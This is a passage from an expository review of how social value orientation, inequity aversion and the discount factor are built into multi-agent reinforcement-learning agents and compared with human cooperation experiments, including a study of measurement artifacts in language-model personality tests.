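Researchers also disagree about how many social parts to build into an agent. The DQN agents in Leibo and colleagues' study have none. In the Gathering game, these agents fired at each other more when apples were scarce. Since they had no hostility, suspicion or idea of a rival's intentions, scarcity and reward learning were enough to produce the conflict. The agents' simplicity made the conflict easier to explain, because a more elaborate agent would have left more possible causes to rule out.

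The drawback is that such agents have no component that represents beliefs about a partner. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, built agents with such a component, which plan in one of two modes. In the cooperative mode, the agent works out what a single planner controlling both players would do for their joint benefit, then carries out its own share of that plan. In the competitive mode, it pursues its own payoff, assuming that the partner is heading for its own goal and ignoring everyone else.

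After each round, the agent compares how likely the partner's moves would have been under each mode and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the partner's intention. It can then choose its own mode with a simple rule, such as tit-for-tat, which copies what the partner did last.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with people playing four games on a small grid. About 50 pairs played each game for 30 rounds. A player earned ten points for reaching a goal and lost one for each attempted move. The round ended as soon as anyone reached a goal, so both players could score only by arriving on the same turn. The team measured how well each version of the model predicted which pairs cooperated more often.

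| Version of the model | Correlation with human pairs, two coordination games | Correlation with human pairs, two social dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Both modes | 0.97 in each | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Competitive mode only | 0.72 and 0.60 | 0.45 and −0.09 |
| Cooperative mode only | 0.78 and 0.91 | 0.30 and −0.03 |

The cut-down versions did worst in the social dilemmas, where people have to decide whether to cooperate at all. This is good evidence that a model of these games needs both modes. But the figures of 0.96 and 0.97 are less impressive than they look, because the model was given each pair's earlier rounds before predicting the next one. A rule that simply predicts every pair will repeat its last round might also have scored well.

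The two kinds of agent also differ in how much experience they need. The Gathering agents trained for 40 million steps, while many human pairs learned to cooperate within 30 rounds. People come to the laboratory with a lifetime of practice, but the gap is still evidence that trial-and-error learning does not fully explain what they do there. However, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built the ability to plan jointly into their agents, so their model cannot explain where that ability comes from.

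Even when a model has more structure, it is still necessary to check what each part does. The cooperative mode contains a weight w for how much the joint plan favours one player over the other. This weight mainly settles who should step aside when only one player can take the short route, although it closely resembles SVO. Both players infer w from past rounds, and their values gradually converge, so w represents a convention between the two players more than a lasting trait of either.

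### The dispute over psychological labels

Critics object to giving program parameters human names at all, because readers can infer more from a name than the parameter justifies. Leibo and colleagues suggest, for example, that the number of units in an agent's neural network may be read as its cognitive capacity. In Gathering, agents with larger networks defected more, so a reader might conclude that clever agents are selfish, a mistake that the name "network size" would not have encouraged. But in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, larger networks led to less defection. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is harder, which is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

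Psychological labels are also useful. Calling a reward weight "SVO" lets the builder use decades of experiments to predict its other effects, such as a change in dictator game choices and almost no change in how ultimatum game responders behave. A neutral name wouldn't suggest these tests. In a learning agent the parameter certainly exists, so the only question is whether it corresponds to the psychological variable it is named after.

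It is often unclear whether a language model has a trait to name. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared the results with data from 20,993 people. Some items are forward-keyed, so an anxious person would agree with them ("I worry about things"), and others are reverse-keyed, so the same person would disagree ("I keep my cool"). A real trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a habit of choosing high or low numbers regardless of the question moves them in the same direction.

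The share of the differences between respondents that comes from this response bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between respondents' average answers to the two kinds of item. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in the models, so the shares were 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every item.

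The problem persisted when Meyer and colleagues observed choices instead of asking questions. In tests of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries, models looked highly consistent when the risky option always had the same label, but the consistency disappeared when the labels were balanced. Similarly, if a prompt for a social dilemma always lists cooperation as option A, a model that tends to choose option A will look cooperative.

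These results are limited to personality and risk, not cooperation, and to models in their default state, without instructions to play a character. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have no lasting dispositions, since questionnaires written for humans, with items such as one about going to parties, may be the wrong way to find them.

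The underlying issue is construct validity, which means whether a measure captures the thing it is named after. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) sets out four forms of it for language models, and they suit parameters in learning agents as well:

- **Convergent validity:** different measures of the same trait agree. An agent with a higher SVO setting should give more in the dictator game and also cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
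- **Discriminant validity:** measures of different traits stay distinct. Raising the SVO setting should not make the agent's forecasts of its partner more optimistic.
- **Predictive validity:** the measure predicts behaviour that the builder did not use to set it.
- **External validity:** the relationships between variables in the agents match those in people.

External validity may conflict with discriminant validity if trusting people also tend to be kinder, as Thielmann and colleagues suspect. The builder can keep trust and kindness as separate parameters in each agent and still give the same agents higher values of both.

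A parameter that has not passed such tests is better described by what it computes. "Weight on other players' reward" is clumsier than "kindness", but it doesn't imply anything the builder hasn't shown.

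## Social value orientation as a reward function

Designers have turned social value orientation (SVO) into a reward formula in two main ways. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, one formula produces a prosocial agent that always cooperates, while the other produces one that cooperates only if its partner is likely to cooperate too. Judging which agent is more like people requires knowing something about how psychologists measure SVO.

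### Measuring SVO in people

Psychologists measure social value orientation with decomposed games, in which a person chooses how to divide money or points between themselves and someone else, much as in the dictator game. Since the other person's move doesn't affect the division, the choice should reflect what the chooser values rather than what they expect the other person to do. One established test, the Triple-Dominance Measure, has nine such choices with three options each. Researchers class a person as prosocial, individualist or competitive if at least six of the nine choices fit that type.

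Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, replaced these classes with an angle. Their Slider Measure has six main items, and in each one a person marks a point on a line of possible divisions. On one line, for example, the person keeps any amount x from 50 to 100, and the other receives 150 − x. The score is

SVO = arctan [(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

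Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible keeps 70 on average and gives 86.7. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 20 and 36.7, so the angle is about 61°. Murphy and colleagues calculated the score of a perfectly consistent person of each type and set the boundaries between neighbouring types halfway between their scores.

| Type | Range of angles | Score of a perfectly consistent person |
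|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.48° if seeking equal shares, 37.09° to 52.91° if seeking the largest total |
| Individualist | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitor | Below −12.04° | −16.26° |

A pure altruist scores 61° rather than 90° because, on some of the lines, the best option for the other person also gives the chooser a high payoff. A builder therefore can't simply copy a person's score into an agent. In the weighted formula described below, an agent with an angle of 61° weights its own reward more than half as heavily as the other player's, which is far from pure altruism.

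The slider is a reliable test. When 46 people took it twice, a week apart, their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and 89% of them stayed in the same category. The figures for the Ring Measure, an older test that also produces an angle, were 0.60 and 68%. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent study, also found the slider the most reliable over a longer interval, but noted that it places random answers in some categories more often than others. This is because someone who marks the middle of every line scores 22.6°, just inside the prosocial range, so a careless participant can be classified as prosocial.

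Across the three tests, about 59% of participants were prosocial and 35% individualist, with very few competitors. The most common score on the slider was 7.82°, which people get by taking as much as they can for themselves but giving the other person the larger amount when their own amount stays the same.

### How well SVO predicts cooperation

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between social value orientation and cooperation. The correlation was 0.23 in studies that paid participants and 0.39 in those that did not. A later and larger meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues found almost no difference between paid and hypothetical games, so 0.39 is probably too high. The estimates for paid games agree much more closely, and Murphy and colleagues found a similar correlation of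 0.24 when 100 people took the slider test and then played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for real money.

Balliet and colleagues found a somewhat higher correlation in games where people give to others (0.29) than in games where they take from a shared stock (0.22). Thielmann and colleagues' estimate was likewise higher for public goods games than for commons dilemmas. SVO did not matter more in one-shot games than in repeated ones, although Balliet and colleagues had expected it to.

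Some of this correlation may come from beliefs rather than values. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues report in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that SVO also predicts how much cooperation people expect from others. An agent whose SVO setting changes only its rewards omits this link between SVO and expectations.

### Joint gain or equal shares

Prosocial people might want the largest total for both players, or they might want equal shares. The two motives lead to the same choice on most tests, because the equal division usually also has the largest total. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to distinguish the motives. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to seeking equality and 45% closer to maximising the total. The most common single pattern, at 29%, was pure maximisation of the total, while the choices of those who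 cared about equality varied more.

Three other experiments, with 157 students, found a stronger preference for equality. Prosocials chose equal shares over a larger unequal total, even when the unequal division would have paid both people more. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated or defected according to what they believed or knew the other player was doing. *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (2008) therefore proposes revising the theory to emphasise equality more.

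Prosocials may not be the only people who want equal shares, however. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, found that individualists also demand equal outcomes when the players depend on each other, and suggested that norms of fairness can override SVO. If so, a builder may need separate parameters for concern about others and for fairness.

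### Two formulas for one name

The weighted formula adds the two players' rewards together, in proportions that depend on the angle θ:

U = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

At 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 45° both agents' rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other agent's reward counts. At negative angles between 0° and -90°, a share of the other agent's reward is subtracted. The formula closely matches the idea of SVO as a weight on another person's outcome.

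McKee and colleagues instead give the agent a target for how reward should be distributed. The agent loses utility in proportion to the gap between this target angle and the angle it observes:

U = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle is arctan(other's reward / own reward), which is 45° when both players earn the same amount. The weight w sets how much the gap matters. In groups, "other's reward" in both formulas is usually the average reward of all the other players.

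The table applies both formulas to the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with an angle of 45°. The target formula uses angles in radians and a w of 2.

| Own move | Partner's move | Given payoffs (own, partner's) | Weighted formula | Target formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 0 | 2.83 | 2.43 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 4 | 2.83 | −1.57 |
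| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

The weighted agent is better off cooperating, whatever its partner does, when θ is above about 18.4°. With a cooperative partner, it earns 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ by cooperating and 4 cos θ by defecting, so cooperating is better when 3 sin θ > cos θ, or tan θ > 1/3. With a defecting partner, it earns 4 sin θ by cooperating and cos θ + sin θ by defecting, which gives the same condition. The threshold is the same in both cases because cooperating in this game always lowers the player's payoff by one point and raises the partner's by three. Above it, neither greed nor fear gives the agent a reason to defect, so it doesn't need to trust its partner.

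The target agent does better by copying its partner, provided w is large enough. With a cooperative partner, cooperating gives a reward of 3 and defecting gives 4 − wπ/4, because payoffs of 4 and 0 are 45° (π/4 radians) from the target angle. Cooperating is therefore better if w exceeds 4/π, or about 1.27. With a defecting partner, defecting is better whatever the value of w, because it gives a payoff of 1 and equal shares, while cooperating gives a payoff of 0 and very unequal shares.

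So the target formula turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With w at 2, it removes greed but raises fear from 1 point to 2.57, and the agent will cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more than 82% likely to do so. A larger w lowers this threshold, but it always stays above 50%. If an agent combines the target formula with a model of trust, trust should affect its cooperation even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With the weighted formula, trust makes no difference at angles above 18.4°.

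With w still at 2, the agent always defects if its target angle is below 36.8°, copies the move it expects from its partner if the angle is between 36.8° and 81.8°, and always cooperates above that. In this game, the weighted agent switches directly from always defecting to always cooperating.

The experiments on equality favour the target formula for many prosocials, since those participants also cooperated with cooperators and defected on defectors. Dictator games support the target formula too. When dividing a fixed sum, an agent with the weighted formula keeps everything if θ is below 45° and gives everything away if θ is above 45°. It never prefers an even split, which a person who cares about equality would choose. An agent with a target of 45° and a large enough w splits the sum evenly.

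But the target formula describes selfish people poorly. An agent with a target of 0° loses utility whenever anyone else earns anything, because that moves the observed angle away from zero. On the slider item where the chooser gets 85 regardless and the other person gets between 15 and 85, this agent would give the other person 15, whereas a person with the most common slider score gives 85. So an agent labelled individualist under this formula is partly a competitor, while a weighted agent at 0° is indifferent to others.

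The target formula also depends on the size of the rewards. Payoffs of 1 and 1 give the same observed angle as payoffs of 100 and 100, but the agent's own reward is 100 times larger in the second case. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma doubles, w must exceed 2.55 instead of 1.27 for the agent to cooperate with a cooperator. A builder who moves an agent from one game to another therefore has to choose w again, and the same target angle may no longer mean the same amount of concern for others. The weighted formula avoids this problem because doubling all payoffs doubles both of its terms.

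A 45° angle has a different meaning in larger groups. Because the formula averages the other players' rewards, a 45° agent in a group of five gives each of the other four a quarter of the weight it gives itself. To weight everyone equally, it needs an angle of about 76°. Human SVO tests involve one other person, so they can't show whether the 45° or the 76° agent corresponds to a human prosocial in a group.

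### Populations of agents with different targets

Four years after Austerweil and colleagues' work on grid games, McKee and colleagues gave agents in the same population different amounts of concern for others. They trained populations of 30 agents on two games, repeatedly drawing five at random to play together for 1,000 steps.

In HarvestPatch, the agents collect apples that grow in separate patches. Apples regrow faster when more are left nearby, but a patch never recovers once the agents have eaten its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if the agents keep a nearby river clean, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean the river. In both games, each apple is worth one point, and an agent can spend a point to fine another agent 50 points.

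For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 populations whose agents all had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, then 80 mixed populations with targets drawn from bell curves around five means. The table gives the average total return and a measure of equality, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
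|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Identical | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Identical | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Of the three types of homogeneous population, altruists earned the most, but a few agents took most of the reward. A target of 90° is met only when the others earn reward and the agent itself earns none, so not every agent in a group can meet it. Most agents learned to support the group and leave the apples alone, while a minority specialised in eating them. McKee and colleagues point out that Kelley and Thibaut had described the same difficulty in human pairs, where, if one person acts for the other's benefit, the other often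 does better by following their own interests.

The formula makes this split easier. Even an agent with a target of 90° receives full reward for every apple it eats, and its penalty for missing the target is limited. In HarvestPatch, w was 0.2, so the penalty could not exceed about 0.31 points per step, less than a third of the reward for one apple. The agents that ate most of the apples earned more than enough to offset this penalty. A weighted agent at 90° would get no reward from its own apples, so it might not divide the work in this way.

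To take inequality into account, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. It was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. They conclude that diversity helps agents learn more general behaviour, because an agent in a mixed population meets many different groups and can't rely on a fixed role.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The identical populations had targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, but the mixed ones did best with an average target of 75°. Their success could come from that average rather than from the variety. The only direct comparison is at 45°. There, mixing raised the total return from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch, which is well within the variation between runs, and left it close to zero in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in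 HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but had no significant effect in Cleanup.

*Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024) provides some independent support for mixed populations. In its evolutionary model of public goods games, cooperators with different preferences can coexist, and concern for others promotes cooperation more effectively than self-interest. However, strategies in the model spread by evolution, so the results are weak evidence of what an individual agent will learn.

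The results at 45° matter most for modelling people, because human prosocials are much closer to wanting equal shares than to wanting others to have far more than they do. Human prosocials also cooperate more than individualists, but agents with a target of 45° did only slightly better than agents with a target of 0°, and in Cleanup both groups failed almost completely. High returns appeared mainly at targets of 60° and above. A target of 75° means wanting the others to earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as oneself, which very few people want.

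McKee and colleagues' choice of w may be one reason. They tested several values on populations of altruists, picked the best, and used that same value for every population. A prosocial agent might need a larger w before it changes its behaviour, so the experiment does not show that equal-share preferences are useless in these games. A fairer comparison would tune w separately for each target.

McKee and colleagues also looked at individual agents in one successful mixed population per game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave a patch's last apple alone and kept a greater distance from others, which stopped patches from becoming crowded. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and went to the river while there were still apples to eat. These findings resemble the human correlation between SVO and cooperation, and show how the agents cooperated.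 But both populations had a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, so nearly all of their members were more altruistic than a typical human prosocial. The result does not establish whether an agent at 45° would clean more than one at 0°.

### The weighted formula in different games

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues extended this work to games with other incentives in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023). Their summary describes SVO as a target distribution of reward, but their agents use the weighted formula from *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022). The 2020 and 2023 results therefore come from different kinds of agent and are not directly comparable as tests of the same trait.

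Madhushani and colleagues used two-player games in which agents walk around a map collecting green items, which stand for cooperation, and red items, which stand for defection. When one agent hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs that depend on the mix of items each is carrying. The agents then start collecting again, so the same pair meets many times. The researchers trained four agents together, with social value orientation angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and compared them with four agents that had no added reward.

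The payoffs and the formula already determine when cooperating pays in a single meeting:

| Game | R, S, T, P | When cooperating with a cooperator is better | When cooperating with a defector is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 2, 2 | At all four angles | At none of them |
| Chicken | 3, 2, 5, 0 | Above 63.4° | At all four angles |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | Above 33.7° | Above 14.0° |

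Agents with higher angles carried a larger share of green items in all three games, while the four selfish agents behaved alike. The formula predicts this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because 60° and 75° are above both thresholds and −15° and 0° are below both. The experiment confirms that the agents can learn to act on altered rewards in a complicated environment, but it is not independent evidence that the rewards represent human SVO.

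In Stag Hunt, even an agent at 75° has no reason to cooperate with a defector, but a higher angle reduces the amount of trust an agent needs. At 0°, it should cooperate only if its partner is more than 50% likely to do so, and at 75° the threshold is about 11%. In Chicken, with these payoffs, taking turns at exploiting each other earns more than mutual cooperation. The game therefore fails one of the conditions that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma, and an agent that cares about the total has some reason to defect on a cooperator. An agent at 60° still does better by defecting on a cooperator.

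The approach also worked with five players. In the game Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom rewards only the agent that eats it, a green one rewards everybody, and a blue one rewards everybody else. An orange mushroom slightly reduces the eater's reward and destroys some of the red mushrooms. Agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms. Those with low or negative angles ate red ones and sometimes orange ones. Eating an orange mushroom is spiteful, since the agent gives up some reward to make others worse off.

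Madhushani and colleagues then asked whether such a varied set of partners makes good training for a selfish agent. They trained new agents with either the SVO agents or the selfish ones, then tested them with unfamiliar partners, including some that played tit-for-tat. They scaled the scores so that the best agent in each test got 1 and the worst got 0. Agents trained with SVO partners scored slightly higher than those trained with selfish partners in the Stag Hunt (0.88 against 0.86), lower in Chicken (0.70 against 0.75) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.74 against 0.78), and about the same in Externality Mushrooms (0.62 against 0.61).

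Agents trained with SVO partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors in the Stag Hunt, but they learned to defect against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each SVO partner either always cooperated or always defected, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting earns the higher payoff against both. The agents therefore had no chance to learn that some partners reward cooperation and punish defection.

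The choice of formula may partly explain this. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the weighted formula tends to produce partners that cooperate unconditionally, while human prosocials often base their cooperation on what the other player does. Partners with a target of 45° would have a reason to respond to defection with defection, so a selfish agent trained with them might learn to cooperate. Madhushani and colleagues did not try this, and it would be a useful test of whether the more human-like formula also produces better training partners.

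Researchers still use rewards that depend on other players' results. The lever experiment in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) is a particularly clear test of concern for others, because pulling the lever brings the agent itself no reward. In Cleanup, an agent can benefit from its own cleaning, so it is harder to tell whether it is acting out of concern for others.

### Envy and guilt

A related approach represents the desire for equality directly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, started from an economic model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike both earning less than others and earning more. For two players, the formula is

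U = own reward − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the agent is ahead)

Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Hughes and colleagues describe α and β as simple models of envy and guilt, respectively. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator is worth 4 − 4β and cooperating with a defector is worth −4α, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection are still worth 3 and 1. If β exceeds 0.25, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, as it does with a target angle of 45°.

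The target formula, however, depends on the ratio between the players' rewards, whereas inequity aversion depends on the difference. The target formula therefore treats rewards of 1 and 2 as being as unequal as rewards of 10 and 20. Another difference is that inequity aversion allows envy and guilt to have different strengths. Fehr and Schmidt argue that most people feel envy more strongly than guilt, though Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed.

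In a game of many moves, players rarely earn rewards at the same time. If an agent compared rewards step by step, it would feel guilty after every apple it ate and envious after every apple someone else ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore had each agent compare running totals in which older rewards fade, and McKee and colleagues later smoothed rewards in the same way. This smoothing also lets a small weight have a large effect. The best value of β was only 0.05, far too low to change the choice in the one-shot game. But if the running totals keep 95% of their value at each step, a lead of one apple is counted about 20 times, and the guilt it causes adds up to about one point.

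Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and in Harvest, an earlier version of HarvestPatch. Agents without an added reward failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, adding guilt to every agent's reward led two agents to clean the river regularly, and the group earned far more. An agent that is ahead of the others can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, which creates apples for them to eat. Envy did not help, because fining an agent that refuses to clean does not make cleaning more attractive.

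In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among five was enough to stop the others from eating too many apples. It fined agents that got ahead, and they learned to eat less. The fines also destroyed much of the group's gains, as also happens in human experiments with punishment.

An agent with a target of 45° has guilt and envy in equal measure, because it loses utility whether it is ahead or behind. If such an agent cooperates, a builder can't tell whether this comes from its unwillingness to get ahead or its readiness to punish those who do. Recording how often the agents fine each other can help, since frequent fines point to envy. Selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones, and Hughes and colleagues found that guilt produced cooperation only when most or all of the group felt it.

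Hughes and colleagues also ran a control in which they delayed the reward for guilt or envy but left it otherwise unchanged, and the benefits disappeared. This suggests that inequity aversion helps largely because the reward arrives early. An agent that eats too many apples would normally have to connect this with a shortage many steps later, which is difficult to learn. Guilt or envy provides a signal almost immediately, so the agent can learn to cooperate without making that connection.

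A social reward may therefore improve cooperation by making distant consequences easier to learn, even if the builder meant it to represent concern for others. SVO agents could benefit in the same way, because their added reward also arrives long before a patch of apples dies or a river fills with waste. Delaying that reward would show how much of their cooperation depends on its timing.

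## Consideration of future consequences and the discount factor

In a learning agent, the obvious counterpart to consideration of future consequences (CFC) is the discount factor. If the two correspond, raising the discount factor should make agents cooperate more. It does in some games, but Leibo and colleagues found that it made agents cooperate less in both games they built.

### The questionnaire

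Alan Strathman and colleagues published the Consideration of Future Consequences (CFC) scale in 1994. People rate, on a five-point scale, how well each of twelve statements describes them. Five statements describe acting with the distant future in mind, for example doing things that may not produce results for many years. The other seven describe living in the present, for example ignoring warnings because someone will solve the problem before it gets serious. Researchers reverse the scores on these seven and combine all twelve.

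A discount factor is more specific than what the Consideration of Future Consequences (CFC) scale measures. It sets how much reward an agent will give up now for a given reward later, and people who fill in the scale never make such a trade.

The statements also don't specify whose outcomes are at stake. Someone who takes warnings about distant problems seriously may be thinking of their own health, or of a fishery that other people will depend on. One statement is about how much the person's own convenience matters in their decisions, which is close to a question about selfishness. A high score could therefore come from patience, concern for others or both.

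### Who keeps cooperating when the benefits are distant

Kortenkamp and Moore observed that many environmental problems involve two conflicts, one between the individual and the group and one between the present and the future. Most earlier research had studied only the first. Their 112 participants cooperated more when the conflict between present and future was weaker and when the environmental effects were less uncertain, and women cooperated more than men. When the conflict between present and future was strong, the people who kept cooperating at a high level were those who scored high on both CFC and concern for the environment.

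A model with separate settings for patience and values would predict this combination. A discount factor shrinks the value of later outcomes, but it cannot give value to an outcome the agent doesn't care about. Suppose an agent can either eat an apple now or leave it, in which case two apples grow 20 steps later and other players eat them. The table shows what leaving the apple is worth to four agents that differ in their discount factor and in how much they value another player's apple.

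| Discount factor | Others' apples count 0.2 | Others' apples count 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.31 |

Eating the apple is worth 1, so only the agent that is both patient and concerned about others leaves it. Raising the discount factor of a selfish agent would have no effect in this example.

The human evidence that the two traits matter more together than apart is suggestive at best. A sample of 112 is small for detecting such an interaction. Kortenkamp and Moore also measured CFC rather than manipulating it, so some other difference between people could explain the result.

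### Moving the costs and benefits in time

It is easier for an experimenter to change when people are paid than how patient they are. *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits* (Kölle and Lauer, 2018) varied the timing of payments in a public goods game with 248 students. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which was doubled and shared by a group of four, so each member received half a token for every token contributed. The researchers paid out the kept tokens and the shared pot either the next day or after twelve months.

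They also measured patience with twenty choices between €50 the next day and a larger sum (€51.25 to €75) a year later. An asterisk in the last column of the table marks a correlation that differs from zero at the 5% level.

| Kept tokens paid | Shared pot paid | Average contribution | Gave nothing | Gave everything | Correlation with patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | Next day | 9.6 | 22% | 25% | 0.04 |
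| Next day | In a year | 4.6 | 45% | 5% | 0.39* |
| In a year | Next day | 16.4 | 9% | 71% | −0.55* |
| In a year | In a year | 10.2 | 31% | 32% | −0.11 |

Patient students contributed more than impatient ones when the benefits of contributing came late, and less when the costs came late. Patience made no difference when costs and benefits arrived together. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether the costs or the benefits come later, so there is no general link between patience and cooperation for an agent to reproduce.

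Impatience alone cannot explain these contributions. A selfish student should contribute nothing in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, where only the costs are delayed, a selfish student should contribute only if their yearly discount factor is below 0.5, but the typical student's choices implied a factor of about 0.76.

Adding some concern for others gives a better account. Suppose a student values a payment a year away at 80% of its face value. If everything is paid immediately, contributing is worthwhile for this student if they weight every other member's earnings at more than a third of their own. The weight must be more than a half if the benefits are delayed, but only a fifth if the costs are delayed. The same social value orientation (SVO) can therefore lead to different choices when the timing changes.

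The students also expected each other to contribute less when the benefits were delayed and more when the costs were delayed. Patient students expected higher contributions than impatient students did when the benefits were delayed, and lower contributions when the costs were delayed, perhaps because people assume that others are like themselves.

Beliefs explained only part of the effect, however. The students also filled in a table stating what they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, so they did not have to guess what the others would give. Compared with students who faced no delay, they offered about 1.6 tokens less when the benefits were delayed and about 3 tokens more when the costs were. A later version of the study, *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context* (Kölle and Lauer, 2020), reports that timing affected how closely people followed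 the norm, but not which contributions they considered appropriate.

A further experiment measured how much the return on a contributed token had to change to offset a delay. When the benefits came a year late, the researchers had to raise the return by 92% to restore contributions. When the costs came late, they could cut it by 52%. Both figures imply that people discounted by about 50% a year, compared with about 30% when they chose only for themselves. An agent in a group game will therefore probably respond too little to delay if its discount factor is estimated from people's private choices.

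Kölle and Lauer also cite an experiment by Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi in which delaying the benefits in a Prisoner's Dilemma by two weeks cut cooperation from 63% to 45%. At a discount rate of 30% a year, a two-week delay reduces the value of a payment by only about 1%, so the drop in cooperation must have some other cause, such as an extra preference for immediate rewards or a change in what players expect of their partners. An agent with a constant discount factor and a fixed forecast of its partner's behaviour can't represent either of these effects.

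Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In a study of fishermen by Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt, patience was largely unrelated to cooperation in a game without delays. But the more patient fishermen used equipment less likely to deplete their shared fishing grounds, where the benefits of restraint come later.

### Thinking ahead and expecting to meet again

In *Short-sighted greed?*, Sjåstad (2019) tested whether a brief change of focus affects generosity. Online participants read an instruction to consider either the immediate or the long-run benefits of their choices, then restated it in their own words. In one experiment, 410 people decided how much of an imaginary $100 to give to someone who had received nothing.

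When the recipient would learn the giver's name and see their photograph, people focused on the future gave $27.67 on average, compared with $20.34 for people focused on the present. When the choice was anonymous, the averages were $21.00 and $23.65 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A larger experiment, which Sjåstad preregistered, used only public choices. Focusing on the future raised the average donation to charity from $23.60 to $33.01, and the share of people willing to volunteer for a day from 49% to 66%. People who focused on the future also reported more concern for their reputation, which statistically accounted for most of the effect. But they answered the questions about reputation after choosing, so some may have been explaining their decision to themselves.

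Sjåstad writes the value of giving as

V = Give × [A + (LT × R) − C]

where A is the pleasure of giving, R is concern for reputation, C is the cost and LT is long-term thinking. LT has the same role here as a discount factor, because it multiplies a benefit that arrives later. If there is no reputation to gain, R is zero and long-term thinking has no effect. For the same reason, a patient but selfish agent has no motive to be generous if the other agents can't recognise it or remember what it did. Sjåstad's choices were hypothetical and the dictator game is not a social dilemma, so the results support this prediction only indirectly.

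Van Lange, Klapwijk and Van Munster (2011), in *How the shadow of the future might promote cooperation*, varied how long people expected an interaction to last. They told some of their 100 participants that they would play one round with a partner, and the others that they would play ten rounds with the same partner. Each player had ten coins, which were worth 50 cents to their owner and one euro to the other player. Participants learned that the partner had already given five coins, then chose how many to give in return. No one played a second round.

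The analysis covered 33 individualists and 45 prosocials. Individualists gave 3.00 coins on average if they expected one round and 4.79 if they expected ten. Prosocials gave 5.35 and 5.23 respectively. The effect across both groups was not statistically significant, and the effect among individualists is based on few people. Still, it makes sense that the future matters most to those who would otherwise have no reason to cooperate.

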